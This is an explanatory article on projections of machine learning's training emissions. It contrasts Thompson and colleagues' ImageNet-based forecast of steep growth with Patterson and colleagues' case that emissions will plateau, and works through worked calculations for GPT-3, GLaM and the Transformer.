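# Will the carbon emissions of machine learning rise or level off? The projections and their disputed assumptions

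## How the emissions of training a model are worked out

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a computer program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers build the largest models in data centres, where thousands of specialised chips run for weeks at a time. Much of the world's electricity still comes from burning coal and gas, so powering these chips emits carbon dioxide. Researchers have argued since about 2019 over how large these emissions are and whether the total will keep growing.

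That argument centres on two projections. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, extrapolated from past progress in image recognition, and a year later they warned that training one better model could emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, quoted that warning but predicted that emissions from training will level off and then fall before 2030 if the whole field adopts clean power and efficient models, chips and data centres. Although the warning is about a single model and the prediction is about all training, both use the same short calculation. Most of the dispute is about how fast each of its few terms will change.

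### Training, inference and benchmarks

A model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion of them. *Training* is the computation that sets the parameters from data, before anyone uses the model. The training program gives the model an example (such as a labelled photograph or a passage of text with the next word hidden), measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

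*Inference* is running the trained model to produce answers. A training run uses energy once, while inference uses it with every query for as long as the model stays in service. According to Patterson and colleagues, inference used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and training used the rest. The two projections cover only training.

Researchers compare models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions or images. ImageNet, the benchmark behind the New York City comparison, is a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the name of the object in it. The usual score is the *top-1 error*, the share of test images for which the model's first guess does not match the label. A model whose first guess is right for 90 out of 100 images has a top-1 error of 10%.

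Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The calculation for one training run

The formula has two steps, which Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out as follows:

energy = number of processors × hours of training × average power per processor × PUE

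emissions = energy × carbon intensity

The first three terms give the electricity that the computing equipment uses. "Power per processor" includes the chip's own power and a share of the power used by the memory, fans, network links and the ordinary computer that feeds the chip its work. As *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) points out, an error in estimating the equipment's electricity use carries through to any figure for the whole building.

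*Power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and power losses add 50% to the equipment's energy use. The American average in 2020 was 1.59, while Google's Iowa data centre had a PUE of 1.11.

*Carbon intensity* is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. "Equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases, such as methane and nitrous oxide, are counted as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The American average in 2020 was 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.429 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

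GPT-3 makes a good worked example because OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues several of the figures directly.

| Quantity | Value for GPT-3 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips | Assumption, from an Nvidia press release |
| Training time | 14.8 days (about 355 hours) | Total computing divided by the chips' speed |
| Average power per processor | 330 watts | OpenAI's measurement |
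| Electricity for the equipment | about 1,170 MWh | Product of the three rows above |
| PUE | 1.10 | OpenAI |
| Total electricity | 1,287 MWh | 1,170 × 1.10 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.429 t per MWh | American average for 2020 |
| Emissions | about 552 t | 1,287 × 0.429 |

A passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back emits about 180 tonnes for the whole aircraft, so training GPT-3 emitted roughly as much as three such round trips.

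The number of chips is a guess, but an error in it would not change the estimate, since a tenth as many chips would have run for ten times as long and used the same electricity. The carbon intensity matters far more, and it is a national average rather than a figure for the Microsoft data centre where OpenAI trained the model. Individual grids can differ a good deal from such averages. Google's site in North Carolina drew on a grid at 0.201 tonnes per megawatt-hour in April 2020, and its site in Taiwan on one at 0.545 in September 2019. The same 1,287 megawatt-hours would have produced about 259 tonnes in North Carolina and 701 in Taiwan.

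PUE is easy to count twice. The 1,287 megawatt-hours already include the overhead, so a reader who multiplies by 1.10 again gets 607 tonnes instead of 552. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), a review that gives the same basic formula, could lead readers to make this mistake, because it lists 1,287 megawatt-hours next to emissions of 502 tonnes before PUE and 552 after. The 502 tonnes correspond to the 1,170 megawatt-hours that the equipment alone used.

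### The same calculation as a chain

Nobody knows how many chips a developer will run in 2030, or for how many hours. For forecasting it helps to start from the amount of computing instead:

emissions = computing ÷ hardware efficiency × PUE × carbon intensity

*Hardware efficiency* is the number of operations performed per unit of energy, in FLOP per joule. The calculation no longer includes the number of chips or hours, because together they only determine how quickly the work gets done.

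This method gives the same answer for GPT-3. Each V100 performed 24.6 trillion FLOP per second and drew 330 watts, or 330 joules per second, which makes about 75 billion FLOP per joule. Dividing GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by that gives 4.2 trillion joules, or 1,170 megawatt-hours. Multiplying by PUE and carbon intensity gives 552 tonnes.

The calculation has to use the efficiency that chips achieve in practice. A V100 has a theoretical peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and a rated power of 300 watts, but using these figures would give about 99 tonnes for GPT-3, less than a fifth of the proper figure. Patterson and colleagues found that the theoretical performance per watt of graphics chips such as the V100 was 3.5 times the measured value on average, compared with 1.6 times for Google's own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs).

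*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of calculation to estimate emissions for thousands of publicly available models whose developers had disclosed little. It adds a factor for restarts, debugging and warm-up, which lengthen real training runs. It also assumes that a chip working at half its capacity draws half the power, so the chips' utilisation rate cancels out. This understates the energy used when utilisation is low, because an idle machine still draws about 60% of its average power, according to *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

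Hardware efficiency depends on the program as well as the chip, which further complicates the calculation. In one of the 2021 comparisons, Google researchers had found a language model, the Evolved Transformer, that matched the older Transformer with 36% fewer operations. On the same type of chip in the same data centre, electricity use fell by only 16%, from 221 to 185 kilowatt-hours, because the chips performed the newer model's operations more slowly. Energy use doesn't always track FLOP, in part because moving data also takes energy. Patterson and colleagues note that one access to main memory takes roughly 6,000 times the energy of a 16-bit operation, and they advise against using FLOP alone to estimate energy. A discrepancy of this size matters less in a forecast over years in which computing grows many times over than in a comparison of two models, and the chain remains the practical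 way to make a forecast.

### How growth rates combine

Since the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. Write *c* for the factor by which computing grows in a year, *h* for hardware efficiency, *p* for PUE and *i* for carbon intensity. Emissions then change each year by the factor

c × p × i ÷ h

and they fall only when this is below 1, that is, when the improvements in the last three terms together outrun the growth of computing.

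Modest differences in the assumed rates can determine whether projected emissions rise or fall. In an invented example, computing doubles every year (*c* = 2), hardware efficiency improves by 40% (*h* = 1.4), PUE falls by 1% (*p* = 0.99) and carbon intensity falls by 5% (*i* = 0.95). The yearly factor is 2 × 0.99 × 0.95 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.34. Emissions therefore rise by 34% a year, even though hardware efficiency, PUE and carbon intensity all improve, and after five years they are 4.4 times as high. If computing grows by 40% a year instead, the factor drops to 0.94, and after five years emissions are about a quarter lower. Emissions stay level if computing grows by about 49% a year.

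Some of the three helpful terms can improve more than others. PUE cannot go below 1, so a data centre already at 1.10 can save at most another 9%. Moving work from an average American site at 1.59 to one at 1.10 saves 31%. Both are one-time savings. Carbon intensity can in principle fall to zero, which would eliminate emissions from electricity however much computing is done. It therefore has the most potential to reduce emissions, and it is also the term that accounting rules affect most.

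The ImageNet projection derives the amount of computing, the term that pushes emissions up, from a *scaling exponent*. This is the power *k* in the rule that cutting the error by a factor of *n* takes *n*ᵏ times as much computing. If the exponent were 3, halving the error would take eight times as much computing; if it were 10, about a thousand times. *Algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, works in the opposite direction. The Evolved Transformer is a small example. A developer who needs less computing for the old result may use less, or may put the saving into a larger model or more training runs. Economists call this extra use a *rebound effect*, and it can cancel part or all of the saving.

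### What an emissions figure includes

Everything so far concerns *operational emissions*, which come from the electricity that runs and cools the hardware. *Embodied emissions* come from making the chips, servers and buildings. Neither the 552 tonnes for GPT-3 nor the 2022 prediction of a plateau includes them.

Operational emissions are calculated in two ways. *Location-based emissions* are based on the grid that supplies a site, whatever contracts the company has signed. *Market-based emissions* are what remains after the company subtracts electricity covered by clean-power contracts and certificates. The GHG Protocol, whose standards most companies use for emissions accounting, requires both figures where such contracts exist. It is revising its market-based rules, and its standards board asked in July 2026 for further work on several alternative approaches, according to GHG Protocol's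 *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

A *carbon offset* is a purchased claim that emissions were avoided or removed somewhere else, for example by protecting a forest. It doesn't change the emissions from a company's electricity, but the company counts it as a credit against them.

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Google, give figures that allow all these categories to be compared. Google's electricity in 2023 had a carbon intensity of 366 grams per kilowatt-hour on the location-based count and 135 on the market-based one. Performing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations on Google's TPU v4, a chip from 2020, would take about 606 megawatt-hours at the average efficiency of the company's fleet. That comes to 223 tonnes location-based or 83 tonnes market-based, plus 25 tonnes for a share of the manufacturing and construction. The location-based figure without manufacturing is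 the closest match to the 552 tonnes for the original run, and it shows an improvement of about two and a half times. The improvement looks fivefold if the 552 tonnes are instead compared with the 107 tonnes in Schneider and colleagues' own example for this chip, which adds the market-based emissions to those from manufacturing and construction.

For some companies, reported emissions depend heavily on whether the count is location-based or market-based. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of three language models. The model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* puts the location-based emissions of training all three at 11,390 tonnes. The largest model accounts for 8,930 of those, about sixteen times the figure for GPT-3 four years earlier. The market-based total on the same card is zero, because Meta matches all of its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy.

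## The case that emissions will rise: extrapolating ImageNet progress

Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso found that the computing a model needs grows very steeply as the model improves. They concluded that developers would soon have to change their methods or accept slower progress.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues published this argument three times, with different numbers. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* appeared in July 2020 as a preprint, a paper shared before peer review. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, added the comparison with New York City. In July 2022 they replaced the preprint with a long revision with more data, a steeper scaling exponent and much lower projected costs.

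### Why theory predicts a high price

The theoretical part of the argument has two steps, one about data and one about parameters. Training examples are noisy, and a model has to average the noise out. Similarly, a pollster who wants to halve the margin of error has to interview four times as many people. According to statistical theory, a model's typical prediction error falls at best as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so cutting the error by a factor of k requires at least k² times as many examples.

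The parameters have to grow too. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large layered networks, usually works with more parameters than there are examples. Noisy Student, the best ImageNet model when the 2020 preprint came out, had 480 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. If the parameters are to stay ahead of the examples, they must also grow by k². Every example passes through the whole network, so the computing for training is proportional to the two multiplied together:

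computing ∝ parameters × examples ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times as much computing, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times as much. The actual amounts could be far higher. Strictly, these lower bounds apply to errors that shrink as 1/√n. The 2020 preprint argues that top-1 error is close enough for the same analysis because it is also an average over examples, but concedes that the two kinds of error are not always equivalent.

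A small simulation in the preprint illustrates why anyone would accept such a trade-off. The team created a prediction problem with 1,000 possible variables, only 10 of which mattered. A model that used exactly those 10 reached a certain accuracy after 15 observations, while a model that fitted all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to reach the same accuracy. Regularisation, a technique that pushes unneeded parameters towards zero, reduced this to 175. It saved much less computing, because the program still had to estimate all 1,000 parameters.

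The small model works well with little computing only if an expert picks the right variables. If the expert leaves out one that matters, the model stops improving no matter how much data it gets. Deep learning does well on photographs and language because nobody has to pick the variables in advance, but this flexibility requires more computing. The team writes that deep learning uses so much computing "not by accident, but by design".

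### The exponent in the published record

To find out how much computing power past progress had required, the team collected 1,527 papers for the 2022 revision and read them manually. The papers came from nine fields, including image classification, machine translation and speech recognition. Most gave no details of the computing used. Of the 785 models in these papers, 91 had enough information to count the operations performed in training, a measure the team calls *network operations*. For 114, the team could estimate *hardware burden* by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Hardware burden is less precise because it depends on how efficiently a program uses its chips.

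ImageNet had by far the most data. The team plotted each model's top-1 error against its computing, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On such a plot a power law is a straight line, and they fitted

log(1/error) = α + β × log(computing)

The scaling exponent is 1/β. For the 80 ImageNet models with a count of network operations, β was 0.082, and the results table gives an exponent of 12.1. The main text rounds β to 0.08, which makes the exponent 12.5, so halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much computing. The exponent's 95% confidence interval is 10.6 to 14.1, or about 1,500 to 17,500 times as much computing per halving. Computing alone accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' error rates.

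The 2020 preprint estimated the exponent of 9 from 51 models. Its fit was looser, with an interval from 7 to 13.9, and explained only 43% of the variation. It also used a narrower measure, the operations in a single pass through the network, which reflects a model's size but not how long its developers trained it. The rise from 9 to 12 is therefore not evidence that progress on ImageNet became harder between 2020 and 2022.

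The 2022 result held up when the team varied the method. Restricting the analysis to the most efficient tenth of models gave an exponent of 11.9. An exponential curve, on which computing requirements climb even faster, fitted slightly worse than the power law. For benchmarks other than ImageNet, the team had only hardware burden data, covering 12 to 20 models per benchmark. The exponents were 10.5 for answering questions about a text, 16 for locating objects in images and 37 for picking out names in a text, with an interval of 20 to 200 for the last.

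Methods also improved over the same years, so better algorithms might have lowered the error while computing merely grew alongside them. To test this, the team added the year of publication to the regression, which raised the share of variation explained from 71% to 82%. In this version, each year lowered the logarithm of the error by 0.022, and each tenfold increase in computing lowered it by 0.065. A year of algorithmic progress therefore reduced the error as much as multiplying computing by 10^(0.022/0.065), or about 2.2, and three years reduced it as much as multiplying computing by about ten.

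That is fast progress, but it didn't weaken the link with computing. The exponent rose to 15.5 because the simpler fit had counted gains from better methods as gains from computing. Developers had evidently adopted every improvement in method and increased computing as well. For comparison, the computing used for the largest AI systems grew about tenfold *every year* from 2012 to 2019. The preprint had already given the same three-year figure in 2020, with the caution that algorithmic progress may mostly reduce the computing needed to reproduce old results, and that the search for better algorithms may itself take a lot of computing.

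### Why the team measured the whole field

Other researchers had found lower exponents by training one kind of model at several sizes. The exponent for NASNet, a family of image classifiers from Google, was 5.3. If that exponent held for the whole field, halving the error would take about 40 times as much computing instead of 5,000 times as much.

Thompson's team argue that such experiments are misleading because they mostly show how a good model gets worse when its developers shrink it. They imagine a model that becomes useless if training stops a single operation early. On a graph of error against computing, the model would appear to improve enormously with almost no extra computing, but this would not help anyone beat the current record.

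They offer two pieces of evidence. First, if NASNet's exponent held at larger sizes, a version with as much computing as XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the actual record, but no such model had appeared. Second, EfficientNet, a family that stays close to the best known performance at almost every size, had an exponent of 12.3, compared with 12.2 for the whole field on the same measure. The match with EfficientNet is the better evidence, since the larger NASNet might be missing only because nobody had tried to build it.

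### From the exponent to New York City

The steep exponent matters for emissions because better chips supplied very little of the extra computing. In 2012 AlexNet, the model that began the deep-learning boom, took five to six days to train on two graphics chips. By 2018 NASNet-A had halved AlexNet's error using more than 1,000 times as much computing. According to Thompson and colleagues, better hardware accounted for a factor of six. The remaining factor of roughly 170 came from using more chips or running them for longer, which raises electricity use almost in proportion.

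The team extended the fitted line to error rates that nobody had yet reached, read off the amount of computing required, and converted it into a cost in dollars and emissions in pounds of carbon dioxide at the rates of existing hardware. They first based the conversion on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In 2022 they switched to newer cloud prices and to carbon estimates by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. The projection therefore has computing growing while hardware efficiency, PUE and carbon intensity stay constant.

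In the 2021 article's chart, error would fall to 5%, the main target, in 2025 if the recent pace of improvement continued.

| | 2020 preprint | 2021 article | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exponent in the text | 9 | at least 9 | 12.5 |
| Best error at the time | 11.5% | not given | 9.0% |
| Computing for 5% error | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| CO2 for 5% error | 10¹⁰ lb (4.5 million tonnes) | a month of New York City's emissions | 10⁸ lb (45,000 tonnes) |
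| Cost for 5% error | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

In 2022, the projected emissions and cost both fell to a hundredth of the earlier figures. By the 2021 article's comparison, training the model would emit as much as New York City does in about seven hours. That would still be a lot for one model, about 80 times the 552 tonnes for GPT-3 and about five times the location-based emissions of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

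Neither headline figure follows from the exponent of 9 given beside it in the text. Going from 11.5% to 5% cuts the error by a factor of 2.3, and 2.3⁹ is about 1,800. The table in the 2020 preprint instead has computing rise by a factor of 100,000. That corresponds to an exponent of about 14, which the team had obtained from a separate fit of hardware burden to just 13 models. With the ninth power, the same starting point would have led to emissions of roughly one-fiftieth of the New York City figure.

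The 2022 revision also bases its projection on the hardware-burden fit, now with 104 models and an exponent of 10.8. For about two-thirds of these models, the team had no hardware data and converted network operations into hardware burden. In the paper's calculation, cutting the error from 9% to 5%, a factor of 1.8, multiplies the burden by 567 (the rounded exponent gives about 570). That raises the burden from about 10²³ FLOP to nearly 10²⁶. An exponent of 12.1 would have given a factor of about 1,200.

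Two changes account for the hundredfold drop in about equal parts. Lowering the exponent from 14 to 10.8 cuts the computing needed to go from 11.5% to 5% by a factor of about 14. Starting at 9% instead of 11.5% cuts it by another factor of 14. The combined reduction is about 200-fold, but the table shows 100 because the team rounded every entry to a power of ten. Cleaner electricity contributed almost nothing, since emissions per operation at the 5% target are about the same in both versions. Such a large revision after only two years shows how sensitive the forecast is to its starting point and slope, which critics have questioned.

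The projections become absurdly large at lower error rates. For an error of 1%, the 2022 table gives 10³³ FLOP and 10¹⁶ pounds of CO2, or 4.5 trillion tonnes, which is over a hundred times the world's annual emissions. With an exponential curve instead of the power law, even the model with 5% error would emit 4.5 billion tonnes. The team judged that the two curves fit the existing data about equally well, and described the power law as the more optimistic.

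### What the authors conclude

Thompson's team states in all three versions that it doesn't expect anyone to pay these costs. In the 2021 article, they write that the extrapolation would be unreasonable if it assumed that researchers would follow the curve to the end. They use it to show how much efficiency must improve. If reaching 5% takes 567 times as much computing, better chips and algorithms together must improve efficiency by about that factor before the target becomes affordable. Otherwise, researchers will give up on the problem and progress will stall.

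The article gives examples of developers who had already begun to limit their work because of cost. OpenAI's researchers found a mistake in their work on GPT-3 after spending more than $4 million to train it, and decided they could not afford to retrain it. DeepMind's researchers chose not to try several designs for an important component of their StarCraft-playing system because of the training cost. A large European supermarket chain dropped a model that had markedly improved its sales predictions because its executives judged it too expensive to train and run.

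The team also considered the remedies available in 2022 and did not believe they would yet be enough, even in combination. Google's TPUs had improved 4.9-fold in computing per watt between 2017 and 2020, but specialising a chip for one kind of task brings diminishing returns. Techniques for compressing networks had cut computing by factors of two to eight, but mostly for inference rather than training. Automated searches for efficient designs involve training many candidate models, so they use a lot of computing themselves.

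The revision also responds briefly to Patterson and colleagues, accepting that efficient chips could greatly reduce the carbon impact of training "if one is willing to assume" that most of it happens in state-of-the-art data centres near sources of green energy. The two camps differ mainly on this assumption. The ImageNet argument is about how much computing is needed for progress, and cleaner power would lower the emissions from that computing but not the amount needed.

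The team did see one reason for hope. The exponent is at least 4 in theory but has been 9 to 12 in practice, so much more efficient algorithms may still be undiscovered.

The case for a steep rise in emissions therefore assumes that developers will keep buying better performance with more computing, though they may find the price too high. It also leaves open how many models the world will train. Manso was still making the argument from ImageNet in a 2024 talk, summarised by the Computing Community Consortium (2024).

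By then developers were close to using the amount of computing in the 2022 table, though not to classify images. Elon Musk's company xAI released the language model Grok-3 in February 2025. It was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing in AI.

### A parallel forecast of costs to 2026

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reached a similar conclusion in *AI and Compute* without using any benchmark. They asked how long anyone could afford to continue a trend that OpenAI had reported in 2018. Since 2012, the computing used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than elevenfold a year.

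The cost estimates used Google's cloud rates and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, which kept the estimates low. They put GPT-3 at about $1.65 million. If the trend continued, a model would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. In May 2023 the cost would pass the $13.25 billion that physicists had spent on finding the Higgs boson, and in October 2024 it would pass the yearly budget of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy. In June 2026 training a single model would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States.

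Cheaper computing would hardly have changed the date, because growth this steep uses up any saving within months. The crossing would move to November 2026 if the computing a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chip supply set a limit at about the same time, because by the end of 2025 one model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

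Lohn and Musser presented this as proof that the trend had to end. They expected it to break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected it already had, because GPT-3 and its successors fell below the line. They mention emissions only in an endnote, where they warn readers not to make too much of GPT-3's 552 tonnes and compare that figure with Bitcoin's far larger emissions. But they add, citing Thompson's team, that if the trend continued, emissions would soon become enormous as well.

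The trend did break. The line stood at just over a million petaFLOPS-days (about 10²⁶ FLOP) at the end of 2021, and Grok-3 passed that level more than three years later. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also says that computing for the largest models grew more slowly in the early 2020s than in the decade before. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $40 million. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the trend line was two months from reaching the cost of finding the Higgs boson.

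Lohn and Musser's extrapolated cost of a training run passed American GDP in June 2026. The most expensive run on record at that point had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The extrapolated cost is tens of thousands of times higher. Differences in accounting explain only a tiny part of the gap. Epoch AI counts energy and the wear on purchased hardware, while Lohn and Musser counted cloud rental.

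Spending on the largest training runs nevertheless kept rising after the old trend ended. In Poleg's chart, it grows about tenfold between GPT-4 and mid-2026, and Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing the models in Epoch AI's study, while chips and staff made up nearly all the rest. A developer's budget therefore limits emissions only indirectly, by limiting how many chips the developer can buy.

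## The case that emissions will plateau and then shrink

Thompson's team assumed that computing would grow while hardware efficiency, PUE and carbon intensity stayed constant. In the July 2022 issue of IEEE Computer, Patterson and colleagues answered that all three had been improving by large factors, and that better model designs had also reduced the computing needed for a given result. Their forecast of a plateau depends on the whole field adopting the practices behind these improvements.

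Eight of the ten authors worked at Google, including Jeff Dean, who led its research, and Maud Texier, who led its energy development. Google designs machine-learning chips and rents them out through its cloud, so it would profit if other developers followed the paper's advice. The authors also had measurements that outsiders lacked. One widely cited outside estimate, for a Google project that searched for better model designs, was 88 times too high.

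### The four practices

The team calls its practices the "4Ms". Each one improves a different term in the chain that leads from computing to emissions.

| Practice | What the developer does | Term that improves | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses a more efficient design | Computing | 5–10 times |
| Machine | Uses chips designed for machine learning | Hardware efficiency | 2–5 times |
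| Mechanization | Moves from in-house servers to a cloud data centre | Mainly PUE | 1.4–2 times |
| Map | Picks a location with cleaner electricity | Carbon intensity | 5–10 times |

The main example of an efficient design is a *sparse* model, which uses only a small part of its parameters on each piece of text, while a dense model such as GPT-3 uses all of them every time. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's more recent graphics chips count as specialised compared with general-purpose processors.

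Cloud data centres' 1.4-fold saving comes from their lower PUE. Patterson and colleagues (2021) attribute the rest of the range to factors such as busier servers, since fewer are needed for the same work. The effect of location surprised the team most. In 2020, the carbon-free share of the electricity at Google's American sites ranged from 19% in Nevada to 93% in Iowa.

Multiplying the upper ends of the first three ranges gives a 100-fold saving in energy, and including the fourth gives a 1,000-fold saving in emissions. The team quotes these as "up to" figures. The lower ends give 14-fold and 70-fold savings. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that Google still used both upper figures in its 2024 environmental report.

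Other versions of the argument give more cautious figures for some factors. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) puts the saving from better models at a factor of 3–10. *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (Patterson, 2022), a set of slides from September of that year, recommends that researchers aim for a factor of 2–4 from models and another 2–4 from machines.

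Companies have a reason to follow the first three practices even if they don't care about the climate, because electricity costs money. The 2021 study cites a correlation of 0.99 between a chip's rated power and the total cost of owning and running it, across four generations of TPU. Better chips or models also shorten training time.

### The Transformer: 747 times less carbon in four years

The team's main example is the Transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The team calculated how far emissions would fall if a developer used later methods to train a model of the same quality. Its baseline is a hypothetical training run on Nvidia's P100, a 2016 chip designed for graphics, in an average data centre with a PUE of 1.6 and electricity emissions of 0.488 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

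| Practice | Saving by 2019 | Saving by 2021 | Gain between 2019 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.3 (Evolved Transformer) | 4.2 (Primer) | 3.2 |
| Machine | 5.7 (TPU v2) | 13.7 (TPU v4) | 2.4 |
| Mechanization | 1.4 | 1.4 | none |
| Map | 6.1 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| All four together | 65 | 747 | 11.5 |

Primer, a design from 2021, reaches the Transformer's quality scores 4.2 times as fast. Newer chips raise the saving to a factor of 57, and a better data centre brings the total reduction in energy use to 83-fold. Cleaner electricity cuts emissions by another factor of nine, for a 747-fold reduction overall. The team concludes that anyone who extrapolates from today's efficiency will greatly overestimate future emissions.

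The last column is the most useful for a forecast because it separates continuing progress from one-time gains. A developer can leave an inefficient data centre only once, and doing so brought no further gain after 2019. Models and chips together still improved 7.7-fold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. If computing had grown more slowly than that, electricity use would have fallen. But the rate comes from one fairly small model measured at two points in time.

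Automated searches found both newer designs, the Evolved Transformer and Primer, by training and comparing many small candidates. The search for the Evolved Transformer used 7.5 megawatt-hours, and the search for Primer used 6.2. On Google's chips, the Evolved Transformer saved about 10 kilowatt-hours each time someone trained the original translation model, so about 750 such runs would have saved as much energy as the search used. Google then used the design in Meena, a much larger chatbot, and a single training run saved about 15 times the energy of the search. Such searches can save more energy than they consume if developers use the resulting designs in large models or in very many small ones.

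### GLaM against GPT-3

The Transformer example keeps quality constant. The team's example in which quality also improved is GLaM, a language model that Google trained in 2021, about 18 months after GPT-3.

GLaM has 1.2 trillion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-3, but it is sparse, meaning that it uses only about 8% of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Half of its layers contain 64 alternative blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks two of the 64 for each token. The paper *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two models on 29 language tasks. GLaM averaged 68.1 and GPT-3 65.2 when the models saw a few worked examples first, and 62.7 and 56.9 when they saw none.

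| | GPT-3 (2020) | GLaM (2021) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token in use | 350 billion | 180 billion | 1.9 |
| Electricity for training | 1,287 MWh | 456 MWh | 2.8 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.429 t per MWh | 0.088 t per MWh | 4.9 |
| Emissions from training | 552 t | 40 t | 14 |

Most of the 14-fold reduction came from lower-carbon electricity. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, training GLaM would have emitted about 196 tonnes. Sparsity also saved less energy in training the finished model than the table suggests. GLaM needed half as many operations per token, but it trained on about 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3, so the two runs used similar amounts of computing. The 2.8-fold saving in electricity came almost entirely from newer hardware.

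Google could have stopped training GLaM after 280 billion tokens, when it already matched GPT-3 and had used 213 megawatt-hours, a sixth of GPT-3's electricity. Google kept training to get a better model and more than doubled the electricity use. The total was still far below GPT-3's, so the case supports Patterson's team. It is also a small, measured example of developers using part of an efficiency gain to improve quality.

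### What the location factor includes

The 747-fold and 14-fold reductions leave out Google's yearly purchases of renewable energy, which match all of its electricity use. Patterson and colleagues also argue that one could consider the net carbon impact of machine learning at some companies to be zero if such purchases are counted.

However, the reductions include some clean-power contracts. The team took its carbon intensities from Google's "24/7" method, which Google's *24/7 by 2030* (2020) describes. For every hour, this method counts both the local grid's own mix and the clean power Google has contracted on that grid. This is stricter than yearly matching, which lets a company offset coal power with wind power from another month and region, but the result is still not a location-based figure. The team's 2021 study called emissions "gross" before counting the local contracts and "net"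 after, while the 2022 article uses "gross" for figures that already count them. Du and colleagues label GLaM's 40 tonnes "net".

Iowa, which had the highest carbon-free share of any American site in 2020 according to the 2022 article, illustrates the difference. In December 2020 its grid emitted 478 grams per kilowatt-hour, and Google's wind contracts lowered that to 80. The ninefold factor in the Transformer example implies about 54 grams. The Green Web Foundation's *cloud regions metadata* lists the Iowa grid's 2021 average as 394 grams. At that intensity, the location factor would shrink from nine to 1.2, and the total reduction from 747 times to about 100.

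A few grids are clean enough to give almost the full factor without contracts. Oregon's averaged 60 grams in the same data, an eighth of the baseline. But locations can get dirtier. The carbon-free share at Google's main Iowa region fell from 97% in 2021 to 88% in 2025, according to Google Cloud, and the local grid's emissions rose to 432 grams.

Reviewers of the 2021 study also suspected that training a model at a clean site merely pushes other work to dirtier ones. The team replied that data centres have idle capacity and spare land, that Google's purchases pay for new wind and solar plants, and that large training runs use separate machines and so don't displace ordinary computing. Training can also run far from users, whereas inference often has to be near them to respond quickly. These are good answers for one company choosing where to install its next chips, but the prediction requires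 everyone to make the same choice, and even Google's sites averaged only 67% carbon-free energy in 2020.

### Machine learning's share of Google's energy

The team also measured the electricity that machine learning used across the whole company during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. It added up the consumption of all TPUs and graphics chips, including their servers, network equipment and cooling. To include inference that runs on ordinary processors, the team used a tool that records how much processor time each software library takes, and converted that time into energy. This method probably overestimates slightly, since some of these libraries also do work other than machine learning.

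Machine learning accounted for between 10% and 15% of Google's energy use each time it was measured. Inference took about three-fifths of that and training two-fifths. The count covers research, development and testing as well as finished products, so it isn't limited to final training runs. The team considers the stable share a strong sign that energy use is "not skyrocketing", because use of machine learning had certainly grown over the same period.

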